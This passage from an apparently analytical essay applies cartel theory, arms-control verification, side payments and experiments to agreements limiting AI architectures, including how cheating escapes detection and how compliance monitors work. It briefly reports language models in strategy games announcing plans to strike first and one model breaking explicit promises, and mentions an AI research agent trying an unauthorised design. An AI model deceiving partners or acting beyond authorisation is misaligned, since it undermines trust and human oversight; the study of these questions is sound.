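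The second condition, that the others must want to retaliate, may be harder to meet. At *p* = 0.10 in the invented example, a firm would rather comply even when its rival defects, so its threat to adopt the forbidden design is not credible. A rival that thinks the design is safe could therefore cheat without expecting the firm to adopt it too. The more dangerous the careful parties think a design is, the more they need some other penalty, such as cutting the defector off from chips or customers.

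Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the parties will comply, because cheating from the start is also an equilibrium if everyone expects everyone else to cheat. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that patient firms can sustain anything from no cooperation to full cooperation, and that they may have to discuss their intentions to settle on one outcome.

Parties that cannot sustain a strict limit may still sustain a loose one. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argues that a cartel with slow or patchy detection must set prices only a little above the competitive level, or operate only in areas where it can police prices. An architecture limit might likewise allow a few loops and forbid only latent reasoning. Suppose this cut *g* from 3 to 1, because cheating would bring a smaller gain, and *L* from 2 to 1, because there would be less to lose if the agreement collapsed. At *d* = 0.90,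 the tolerable lag would rise from four months to six.

### When cheating looks like ordinary progress

In the models discussed so far, rivals either know that somebody has cheated or know nothing. In Stigler's model, cartel members usually have to guess, because they cannot see one another's prices. They watch for a rival gaining more customers than chance would explain. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 loses 20. A fair die would produce a result at least that bad about one time in twelve. If the player keeps losing at the same rate and loses 400 rounds in 1,000, the die is almost certainly unfair.

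AI developers release major models far too seldom to collect 1,000 observations of one another. Stigler's figures show how much cheating could go undetected as a result. He assumes that a firm suspects a rival only when its own loss of customers and the rival's gain are both unusually large, which happens by chance about 10 per cent of the time. In a market with two sellers and 20 established buyers, 95 per cent of whom normally stay with their supplier, a price-cutter can then add 6.9 per cent to its sales without arousing suspicion. With 400 buyers, it can add only 1.5 per cent. With 20 buyers of whom 80 per cent normally stay, so that more of them switch even when nobody cheats, it can add 12.6 per cent.

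People who know a secret can also leak it. Stigler calculates that if a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each secret price cut, the chance that it hears about at least one is 63 per cent with 100 cuts and nearly 100 per cent with 1,000. Similarly, if each engineer working on a forbidden model had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, a team of 100 would be more likely than not to leak. If automated research let ten people do the work, the chance of a leak would be below 10 per cent.

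#### A sudden jump in a rival's capability

The most visible sign of a forbidden design might be a model that is suddenly much better than its predecessor. But more computing power or better data could also explain the improvement, and an architecture limit would allow both.

Suppose a firm initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. It expects a cheating developer to make a sudden jump in 50 per cent of quarters and an honest one to do so in 20 per cent. After seeing a jump, it should raise its estimate of the chance of cheating to 22 per cent. If automated research doubles the honest rate to 40 per cent, the estimate should rise to only 12 per cent, because rapid progress is less suspicious. If chip records instead rule out extra computing power, and an honest developer would make such a jump without it in only 8 per cent of quarters, the estimate should rise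 to 41 per cent, which still leaves the rival more likely to be honest than not.

Stigler remarks that an accused price-cutter will protest its innocence or, if that would not be believable, blame a disobedient subordinate. A developer accused of breaking the limits could likewise deny it or blame an AI research agent for trying an unauthorised design.

#### Punishing without proof

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains why firms might have to punish a rival that is probably innocent. In its model, the members of a cartel agree to restrict output, but none can see what the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if somebody overproduces and also if demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then restrict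 output again.

In equilibrium no firm cheats, and all the firms know that a low price means only that demand was weak. They still carry out the punishment, because if they let low prices pass, each would have reason to overproduce in the months when prices were high. Green and Porter illustrate this with a trade association that publishes weekly prices. If the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of setting off a punishment in a normal week, and each punishment lasts ten weeks, there is about one punishment a year, so the members spend a fifth of their time punishing one another although nobody has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, which the two economists think their model fits well.

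False alarms do much more damage if punishment is permanent. Let *f* be the monthly chance of an alarm when everyone complies and *i* the chance when somebody cheats. If any alarm ends the agreement for good, a firm complies when

*g* ≤ *d*(*i* − *f*)*L* / [1 − *d*(1 − *f*)].

False alarms make cheating more attractive because they reduce the extra risk that a firm runs by cheating, *i* − *f*, and shorten the life of the agreement, so the firm has less to lose. With *g* = 3, *L* = 2, *d* = 0.90 and an alarm that catches half of all cheating each month, the limit holds at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent but fails at 15 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, it would last only ten months on average before honest progress set off the alarm and ended it.

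Temporary punishment may therefore be the better choice for a cartel, but it would suit limits on AI architecture less well. A cartel can raise its prices again after ten weeks, whereas developers that had spent ten weeks training models with a forbidden design would keep what they had learned. Withdrawing the models could restore a limit on use, but a limit on research would have lost most of its purpose.

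Green and Porter call their assumptions quite restrictive, and two of them fit AI badly. First, they assume a stable industry in which firms know how often prices fall by chance, but AI developers can hardly know how often an honest rival will make a breakthrough next year. Second, they assume that firms cannot punish one suspect alone. Governments could, for example by withholding chips, and a false alarm would then harm the accused party without ending the limit for everyone else. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people would keep punishing opponents they believed innocent.

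### Inspection and the secrets it exposes

Inspectors could find out directly whether a rival has broken the limits, which a jump in its capability leaves uncertain. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for such monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. To reassure a rival, a state has to reveal a great deal, and what it reveals may also help the rival win a war or an arms race.

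In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may respond, for example by attacking or by arming itself. A secret programme has a chance *λ* of succeeding in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability *τ*. With *d* as the discount factor again, and *c* as the cost of the programme, a deal can deter cheating if

*d*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *dλG* − *c*.

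Here *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or an arms race, and the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the cheating state gains from a successful programme, compared with being caught and punished. Suppose that *c* is negligible and *G* is three times *S*. If a secret programme has a 5 per cent monthly chance of succeeding, the other state needs an 11 per cent monthly chance of detecting it. If faster research raises the chance of success to 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 50 per cent.

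But inspectors must also not learn so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping to the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both sides may arm, a situation closer to that of two AI developers.

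Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. The office was responsible both for concealing weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. If an AI developer turned inspectors away, it would be just as hard to tell whether it was hiding a forbidden design or only protecting a permitted one.

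Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in the Cold War and in the years between the world wars, when Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. They chose cases that differed widely and inferred motives from documents and secondary histories. This is good evidence that the conflict is real, but weaker evidence of how often it determines whether states reach an agreement.

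They argue that the conflict is mild when a weapon is large, slow to build and easy to tell from civilian goods, and when few other secrets are kept near it. An architecture has none of these advantages. It is code that a developer can quickly copy to another data centre, and it runs on the same chips as permitted designs. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related difficulty with technologies that have both civilian and military uses, which is that states want to restrain the military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. A ban on all large-scale AI training would be easier to check than a ban on some designs, but it would require the parties to give up much more.

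Architecture is also an extreme case because the thing to be inspected is itself the trade secret. Saddam's security arrangements were only in the same buildings as the suspected weapons work, so a clever enough inspection might have checked for weapons without revealing the security arrangements. But to show that a model does not pass information through the same layers several times, a developer has to show how information does pass through it. If the design is permitted but better than anyone else's, the developer gives away its advantage by proving that it complies.

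A successful inspection could also do harm. If inspectors caught a developer with a forbidden design and published the evidence, they would tell every other party that the design worked and perhaps how to build it. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on a similar dilemma, in which a state that discloses another's cheating may weaken everyone else's reasons to comply.

### A monitor that reports only compliance

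One reply is to appoint a third party that sees everything and reports only whether each developer has complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the conflict in principle. Their model implies that if monitoring revealed no useful secrets, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, each side would detect cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by signing. Signing a ban on research probably would carry a risk, because a party that had kept the ban would have no trained model in reserve and would respond more slowly than if it had never signed.

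A third party must also be trustworthy. Coe and Vaynman mention two fears: that it will favour one side and suppress evidence of cheating, or that one side will infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. A more ordinary danger in AI would be inspectors changing jobs, since anyone competent to judge a frontier architecture would be valuable to a rival developer and would remember the best ideas.

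Instruments can replace some of this trust. For the treaty that abolished intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Similarly, a program could calculate a model's opaque serial depth from its architecture and report only whether the result was below the agreed figure. Both sides could examine the program in advance, and no human inspector would see details that could be useful in a later job.

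This would work best for a rule that left little room for judgement. But parties could still disagree about which parts of a computation count as readable, and a verdict of "non-compliant" without an explanation would not persuade a developer that rejected the definition. To defend the verdict, the monitor might have to reveal the details it had promised to protect. Even the verdict alone reveals some information. If the monitor cleared a developer after a sudden improvement, the developer's rivals would know to look for a better permitted design, better data or more computing power.

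Undeclared models are a harder problem, because a program that checks declared architectures cannot find them. The missile sensor worked because missiles had to leave the factory through a known exit. To find undeclared models, the monitor would also need to know what was running in each party's data centres. Stigler makes a similar point about cartels. Inspecting members' accounts gave them only limited assurance, because the most reliable evidence of the prices charged came from the buyers.

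But monitoring doesn't have to be perfect. The United States accepted the missile treaty's inspections although it knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations. In the example with *g* = 3 and *L* = 2, a monitor with a 3 per cent chance of catching a defector each month would be enough at *d* = 0.98, and occasional spot checks might achieve that without exposing much. At *d* = 0.90 the monitor would need a 17 per cent chance, which would probably require much closer access. Developers would have to grant that access just when a few months' lead, and therefore the secret behind it, had become most valuable.

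## Models of side payments and of parties outside the agreement

When monitoring cannot deter a party from breaking a limit, the others may be able to persuade it to comply by offering a side payment, which is money, access or another benefit given in return. This can work when the party would gain less by breaking the limit than the others would lose.

### When one firm can pay another to comply

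In the invented example, two firms each earned 10 while both complied. At *p* = 0.04, a firm that defected alone gained 6 from its lead and lost 4 from the added risk of disaster, for a net gain of 2.

Suppose now that firm A could make better use of the forbidden design than firm B. By defecting alone, A would gain 10 before counting the risk and 6 after. B would gain only 3 before counting the risk and lose 1 after, so it complies if A does. A's defection would cost B 12, of which 8 comes from A's lead and 4 from the risk. If B cannot follow in time, both firms are better off if B pays A between 6 and 12 to comply. With a payment of 9, A gets 19 instead of 16 and B gets 1 instead of −2.

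If both firms chose at the same time, B would expect A to defect and would defect too, leaving each with 2.16. B would then pay at most 7.84 to have both comply, but A would still need at least 6.

Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, derive the general result that two states choose the policy with the largest combined payoff if they know each other's position and can pay each other freely. Their relative power affects only the size and direction of the payment. Such a bargain can also undo a rule. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American cotton subsidies in 2008, the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year and kept the subsidies. If A's net gain from the design were 15 and B's loss 12, A could pay B to release it from the limit. Both firms would profit, but everyone else exposed to the risk of disaster would have no say.

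### Deposits from equally tempted firms

If two equally tempted firms pay each other to comply, the payments cancel out. Each firm can instead leave a deposit with a third party, which it forfeits if a monitor catches it using the design. At *p* = 0.04 each firm's net gain from defecting alone is 2, so a deposit deters it when the chance of detection times the deposit exceeds 2. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the deposit must exceed 8. With a 10 per cent chance it must exceed 20, twice what the firm earns by complying.

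A deposit just above 8 only turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a firm complies if it expects its rival to comply. A firm that expects its rival to defect gains 4.16 by defecting too, so the deposit would have to exceed 16.64 to make the firm comply whatever its rival did.

According to a chapter published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, an agreed penalty can likewise make compliance the best choice for two countries, but no court can force a state to pay it. A deposit avoids this problem because the third party already holds the money, though the countries still have to trust the third party to judge violations fairly.

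### Why a payment may fail

B can pay A to comply only if B can observe whether A complies. Suppose B pays after an inspection that would catch a violation a quarter of the time. Cheating would then lose A only a quarter of the payment on average, so B would have to offer 24 to offset A's gain of 6, although compliance is worth only 12 to B. For a payment of 12 or less to be enough, the inspection would need at least an even chance of catching A. Alternatively, B could pay 7 and require A to put up a deposit of just over 17, so that A would lose more than 24 if caught.

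B also has to know how much A needs. Suppose B thinks that A's net gain is equally likely to be 6 or 11. An offer of 11 secures the limit but costs B 11. If B offers 6, it pays 6 if A accepts and loses 12 if A refuses and defects, for an average loss of 9. B therefore does better to offer 6, but half the time A refuses and the limit fails, even though a payment between 11 and 12 would have suited both firms. B cannot rely on A to say how much it needs, because A would claim to need 11 even if it needed only 6. Kennard and colleagues find the same kind of failure between states with hidden alternatives to a deal. In some cases, the option of paying even makes agreement less likely, because a policy concession could have won over a reluctant state at a smaller loss.

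Some prizes may be too large for anyone to match with a payment. Kennard and colleagues also model a state whose bargaining position is about to improve. The state can compensate its rival in advance for a moderate shift, but its budget is limited, and if the shift is large enough, no payment it can afford will prevent conflict. A design that promised a lasting lead could cause such a shift. A developer that gave up the design in return for annual payments would also have to trust its rivals to keep paying. Sælen notes in *Side-payments* that a recipient may take the money without complying, and a donor may withhold it after the recipient has complied.

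When there are several potential payers, each may wait for the others to pay. If A's defection cost four firms 3 each, they would together pay up to 12 to prevent it, but none would pay 6 alone. The FAO models this problem for rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve biological diversity. In one case with 20 donors, its formulas imply that donors acting separately would pay about 13 per cent of what they would pay together.

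Paying for restraint may also lead more groups to ask for payment. If B paid A, a second firm with the same design could demand the same amount, and a group that had never planned to work on the design would have a reason to start. Open-source developers would be especially hard to pay off, because nobody would know how many groups might ask.

### Why stable groups can be small

With more than two parties, each may prefer to stay outside and let the others hold back. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, analyse this temptation in cartels. Firms outside a cartel earn more than its members because they can sell as much as they like at the price the cartel maintains. The cartel is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A member that leaves also lowers the price it can charge, so some stable cartel always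 exists among a finite number of identical firms. In one worked example, the stable cartel has exactly three members, however large the industry.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce. The FAO chapter works through one of his models, in which *N* identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut. If country *i* cuts *q*ᵢ and all countries together cut *Q*, it receives

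*wQ* − *cq*ᵢ²/2,

where *w* is the benefit that each country gets from a unit of cuts and *c* determines how fast its own costs rise. A country acting alone cuts *w*/*c*. Each member of a group of *k* cuts *kw*/*c*, because the group counts the benefit to all its members. Comparing what a country gets as a member with what it would get after leaving shows that it stays only if

(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0.

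No group larger than three is stable, whatever the values of *N*, *w* and *c*. The table uses the chapter's figures for ten countries, with *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25.

| Members | Each member receives | A member that left would receive | Penalty needed to keep it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,800 | none |
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 | none |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 600 |
| 6 | 8,800 | 11,800 | 3,000 |
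| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 | 12,600 |

A country that leaves a group of four saves 3,000 in costs. The remaining members then also cut less, so the leaver loses 2,400 in benefits, for a net gain of 600. If it left a group of three, it would save 1,600 and lose the same amount in benefits.

The result depends on what a party expects to happen after it leaves. In Barrett's model, countries expect the others to carry on with a weaker agreement. If the whole agreement collapsed, the payoff to a country that left the group of ten would fall from 20,000 to 3,800, so nobody would leave. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews both assumptions, as well as models in which a country predicts which others would leave after it. In the climate example, the threat to disband is hard to believe because the other nine would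 still receive 16,600 each by carrying on. The threat is more believable for an architecture limit at *p* = 0.04, because firms would want the forbidden design once a rival had it. It could therefore keep a larger group in the agreement.

Repeated dealings do not necessarily solve the problem, because parties can renegotiate. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) argues that after someone cheats, all parties may do better by resuming cooperation than by carrying out a long punishment, so a party that foresees this has less reason to fear being punished. Large agreements in these models tend to survive when they achieve little. In one of the FAO's examples, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation rises from 67 to 102 as the gains from cooperating fall by more than half.

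Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, caution that the consensus that stable agreements have few members rests on particular examples. The figure of three members is therefore a poor forecast for AI. Even if it were right, three members could include most of the leading AI developers, whereas three of nearly 200 countries can do little about the climate.

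### Penalties for leaving and benefits for members

The last column of the table shows how a penalty could make a larger group stable. Benefits that only members receive have the same effect, because a party loses them by leaving. Grabisch and colleagues find that charging countries for leaving a climate agreement can enlarge the stable group. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals of both kinds for AI, including limits on trade with uncertified states and shared benefits for members.

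Paying an outsider to join achieves much less when the parties are alike. In the example, three members could each pay 200 to bring in a fourth country, which would receive the same 6,200 it got outside. Each member's payoff would rise from 4,600 to 5,400, but any of the three could then get 6,200 by leaving. Barrett concludes that payments alone barely change what a self-enforcing agreement can achieve. Payments achieve more when the parties differ, as A and B did. In Sælen's simulations, which use data on real countries, one or two large emitters could pay others to join a climate club that eventually covered a substantial share of global emissions. This result required global benefits of about three times the costs, and the model assumes that members keep their promises.

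Trade penalties can enlarge a group even when its members are alike. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculates that ten identical countries would form five pairs without such penalties. A fairly low tariff on goods from non-members would attract many countries if the agreed carbon price was no higher than about $50 a ton. Some parties may still refuse. Bourany (2024) finds that even with a 50 per cent tariff, the best club would leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, all fossil-fuel producers. A state that expected to win the AI race with a forbidden design could be just as hard to recruit. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, would let reluctant countries avoid tariffs by accepting a lighter obligation, and an architecture agreement could similarly allow second-tier members a few loops.

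A trade penalty deters only if members would impose it, and imposing it usually hurts them too. Barrett argues that the threat is more credible when production would otherwise move to non-members, as with the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Customers and engineers might also move to an AI developer not bound by the limit, which would give member firms a reason to shut it out. But if their governments did so, other businesses would lose access to a better model.

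When enough parties impose such penalties, joining becomes an assurance game. Negotiators can reduce the risk of joining too early by having a treaty take effect only after a minimum number of parties have signed. Barrett adds that a penalty large enough to stop a party from leaving should also stop it from cheating, since the most it could gain by cheating is what it would gain as a non-member. This holds only if the others can see the cheating, because a firm that secretly ran a looped model would also keep the benefits of membership.

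### How one capable outsider changes the payoffs

Suppose A and B are again equally capable, *p* is 0.08, and a third firm, C, stays outside the limit and uses the forbidden design. A firm with the design gains 6 from each rival without it, and a firm without the design loses 8 to each rival that has it.

| A's choice and B's choice | A's payoff with only two firms | A's payoff when C uses the design |
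|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 10 | −6 |
| A defects alone | 8 | 0.64 |
| Both defect | −5.36 | −12.13 |
| A complies alone | −6 | −21.36 |

Without C, each member complies if it trusts the other. With C outside the agreement, each gains 6.64 by defecting even if the other complies, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. A and B are still better off with the limit, getting −6 each instead of −12.13. This holds when *p* is above about 0.043. But when *p* is below about 0.17, each member does better by defecting if the other complies, so they need a deposit or some other penalty. At *p* = 0.08, with a 25 per cent chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed 26.56.

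A weaker outsider gives members much less reason to defect. If C's lead reduced each member's payoff by 2 instead of 8, a member would gain only 0.64 by defecting, and a deposit above 2.56 would be enough to deter it. Closing markets to C could therefore help A and B keep the limit even if C never joined. But if C's model alone created nearly all the danger, A and B's restraint would add almost no safety. Each would get about 2 by dropping the limit, compared with −6 by keeping it.

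A and B together lose 32 from C's use of the design, while C's net gain is 4, or 12 if C believes there is no risk, so a payment much smaller than their loss could persuade C to stop. But once C had stopped, A and B would each gain 4 by defecting alone and could demand the same payment. All three firms would then be equally tempted to defect, and deposits would suit them better than payments.

States might also leave an agreement if a non-signatory gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a likely ground for withdrawal. He recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories could stay ahead of a non-signatory that had begun to build one. But his example is a cap on computing power. A non-signatory that already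 had the chips could adopt a better architecture without building anything, so four months might be too long for the signatories to wait.

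## Experiments, simulations and strategy games

A formal model can show that parties could keep a limit, but it often also shows that they could cheat from the first day. Economists pay people to play the games these models describe in a laboratory to see which they choose.

### How often people cooperate

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of these experiments, two anonymous people play through a computer and see each other's choice after every round. Another round follows with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor *d*. When the game ends, each player gets a new partner and starts again.

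People in these experiments had to learn to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent makes people about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of their first game, but 61 points more likely in the first round of their fifteenth. The parties to an architecture limit would be like first-time players, and might never get a second game in which to use what they learned.

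Even experienced players often defected when lasting cooperation was possible in theory. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of participants opened by cooperating when it was possible, against 14 per cent when it was not. In two experiments with an 87.5 per cent chance of another round, the cooperation rate was 86 per cent in the first and at most 35 per cent in the second. A player who cooperated alone lost about ten times as much in the second, which was the biggest difference between them.

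A stricter condition predicts behaviour better. Suppose a player thinks that its partner is equally likely to cooperate until cheated or to cheat from the start. Cooperating is then worthwhile if

*d* ≥ (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *u* + *v*),

where *u* is what a player gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates, and *v* is what it loses by cooperating with a partner who defects. Both are multiples of the benefit that each player gets from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. When cooperation was possible in theory but failed this test, people cooperated about as rarely as in games with a single round.

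In the invented example at *p* = 0.04, *u* is 2/7.84, or 0.26, and *v* is 4.16/7.84, or 0.53. With a detection lag of *k* months, *d*^*k* replaces *d* and must be at least 0.44. At *d* = 0.90 this allows a lag of up to seven months, less than half the 15 months allowed by the looser condition. Even seven months may be too long, since only 56 per cent of participants cooperated by the seventh game in experiments that passed the stricter test.

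### Punishing on weak evidence

In Green and Porter's model, cartel members punish one another after prices fall, although they know that nobody has cheated. Aoyagi and Fréchette tested how people behave in a similar position in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009). Their 240 undergraduates played a prisoner's dilemma, with a 90 per cent chance of another round in most versions. Many never saw their partner's choice, only a number that averaged 20 if both cooperated, 18 if one defected and 16 if both did, with a random error added. In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff from constant mutual defection and 100 the payoff from full cooperation.

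| What players learned after each round | Highest score in theory | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's choice | 100 | 85 |
| A number with a typical error of 1.4 | 95 | 77 |
| A number with a typical error of 5.7 | 49 | 70 |
| A number with a typical error of 14 | 0 | 47 |
| The partner's choice, but with a new partner every round | 0 | 42 |
| Nothing | 0 | 27 |

Noise reduced cooperation, but by less than theory predicts. When the typical error was almost three times the effect of a single defection, the students still did better than the theoretical maximum. The simple rule of defecting after a low number and cooperating again after a high one best described their choices. So they punished on evidence they knew to be unreliable, but not for long. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) likewise found that people were more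 lenient when monitoring was noisy, and that cooperation survived.

AI developers would find it harder to be lenient than the students did. A student whose partner defected lost 17 cents, and the partner gained 5. The experimenters also gave the students a chart showing how likely each number was after each choice, which AI developers would not have.

There is less evidence on delay. Aoyagi and Fréchette cite an experiment by Cason and Khan in which people contributed about as much to a public good when they learned of one another's choices late as when they learned immediately. But the game had a fixed number of rounds, so it is a poor test of whether a threat of punishment deters less when the punishment comes later.

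### Amnesties and rewards for informants

Weak evidence matters less if someone who knows the truth has a reason to report it. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, studied this with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome, who played in pairs as competing firms. Each firm earned 100 points a round when both charged the competitive price and 180 when both charged the price that maximized their joint profit, but a firm that undercut the joint price could earn 296 and leave its rival with 20.

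Two firms that discussed prices counted as a cartel. The authorities had a 10 per cent chance each round of discovering the cartel and fining each member 200 points, except in a version without enforcement. Members could also report the cartel, either secretly before they saw their rival's price or openly afterwards. Under ordinary fines, a member that reported still paid the full fine. Under an amnesty, a member that reported alone paid nothing, and under the reward scheme it also received its partner's fine.

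| | No enforcement | Fines | Fines with amnesty | Fines with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pair without a cartel formed one in a given round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Cartels that a member reported | not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Share of pairs in a cartel at any time | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |

The amnesty more than halved the share of pairs in a cartel, largely because a member that undercut its partner could protect itself by secretly reporting the cartel in the same round, which 70 per cent did. Rewards barely changed the number of cartels, but prices fell to the competitive level because most people who still formed a cartel were hoping to collect the reward.

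In an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten with single-round games, an amnesty deterred cartels but a reward added no further deterrence. The evidence is therefore firmer for amnesties than for rewards.

Under an architecture limit, the equivalent of a cartel would be a group secretly working on a forbidden design, such as a developer's managers and engineers. An amnesty for the first to come forward would give each of them a reason to distrust the others. Fines without an amnesty could instead give them a reason to trust one another. In the experiment, these fines made cartels rarer but raised prices in those that formed, apparently because members used the fines to discipline one another. When only their partner had cheated, 29 per cent of members reported the cartel openly, although they lost 200 points by doing so.

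Those 200 points were worth one euro, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an engineer would do if informing put their career at risk. Every report was also true and led to a conviction. A real investigator would have to deal with false accusations, and perhaps with engineers who had encouraged a forbidden project in order to report it.

### A race with a safety cost

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people, recruited online, played in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, a company chose safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points. Each company could see the other's past choices and position. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

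The company in front won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often people played safe at maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, although they had predicted more safe play at the higher risk. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the best predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's last move. When a participant was level with a rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would play unsafe next.

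The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played safe, the one in front was less likely to play unsafe next, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two full versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those in front were estimated to be more likely to play unsafe again.

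The rules explain some of this behaviour. A company that finishes behind cannot suffer a setback, so a losing player risks little by playing unsafe. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half, with at most a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The danger also falls only on the company that took the risk, whereas in the invented example a shared disaster gave both firms a reason for restraint. The participants had made no agreement, so the experiment shows how unsafe choices spread in a race but does not test whether people would break a promise to avoid them.

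#### Evolutionary simulations

Han had earlier worked with Pereira, Santos, Lenaerts and others on evolutionary models of AI races to study how regulation and differences between developers affect unsafe behaviour. In these models, simulated players follow fixed rules, and rules that earn more tend to spread because other players copy them. Fernández Domingos and Han apply this method to their own experiment, using four rules: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start unsafe and then do the same.

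When copying strongly favours the more profitable rules, players who are always unsafe do best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, copiers who start unsafe at 60 per cent, and copiers who start safe at 90 per cent.

These results follow closely from the payoffs. Two companies that always play safe earn an average of 59 points each. Two that always play unsafe earn about 61 each at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. There is no dilemma at the lowest risk, because both companies do slightly better when they both play unsafe.

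The model fits the participants' choices best when copying is almost random. A rule that earns 10 points more than another then has only a 52 per cent chance of replacing it when two players compare results. This fit is weak evidence that the payoffs explain people's behaviour.

### Language models as players

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models played a repeated security dilemma in which each gained from mutual restraint but could also gain by attacking first. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. In their messages, the models proposed informal rules, recalled past cooperation, and sometimes announced that they meant to dominate or strike first.

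Results like these can depend heavily on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations of OpenAI's models, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

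In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical models chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a common pot. Without communication, Claude always cooperated and the Chinese model Qwen never did. When the models could talk, Qwen broke 13.3 per cent of its 143 explicit promises, far more than any other model.

If a researcher used one of these models to represent a state, the results would mostly reflect how its developer had trained it. The effect of a third player deserves more weight than any single cooperation rate because it appeared within models that differed greatly in how warlike they were. It also fits the earlier example in which two firms that trusted each other had a reason to defect because a third firm used a forbidden design.

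### Experts playing companies and governments

Strategy games put people who know the field into a much more detailed situation. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game usually had 8 to 12 players, in four teams representing the American government, the Chinese government and two AI companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided their research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decided what happened, partly by rolling dice. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

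When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. In almost every game, the facilitator also explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team accepted.

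Cooperation usually came about when a government took over its companies or formed a partnership with them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chances came from years of building trust, followed by an agreement with rigorous verification. A change of party in the White House often destroyed trust in existing agreements.

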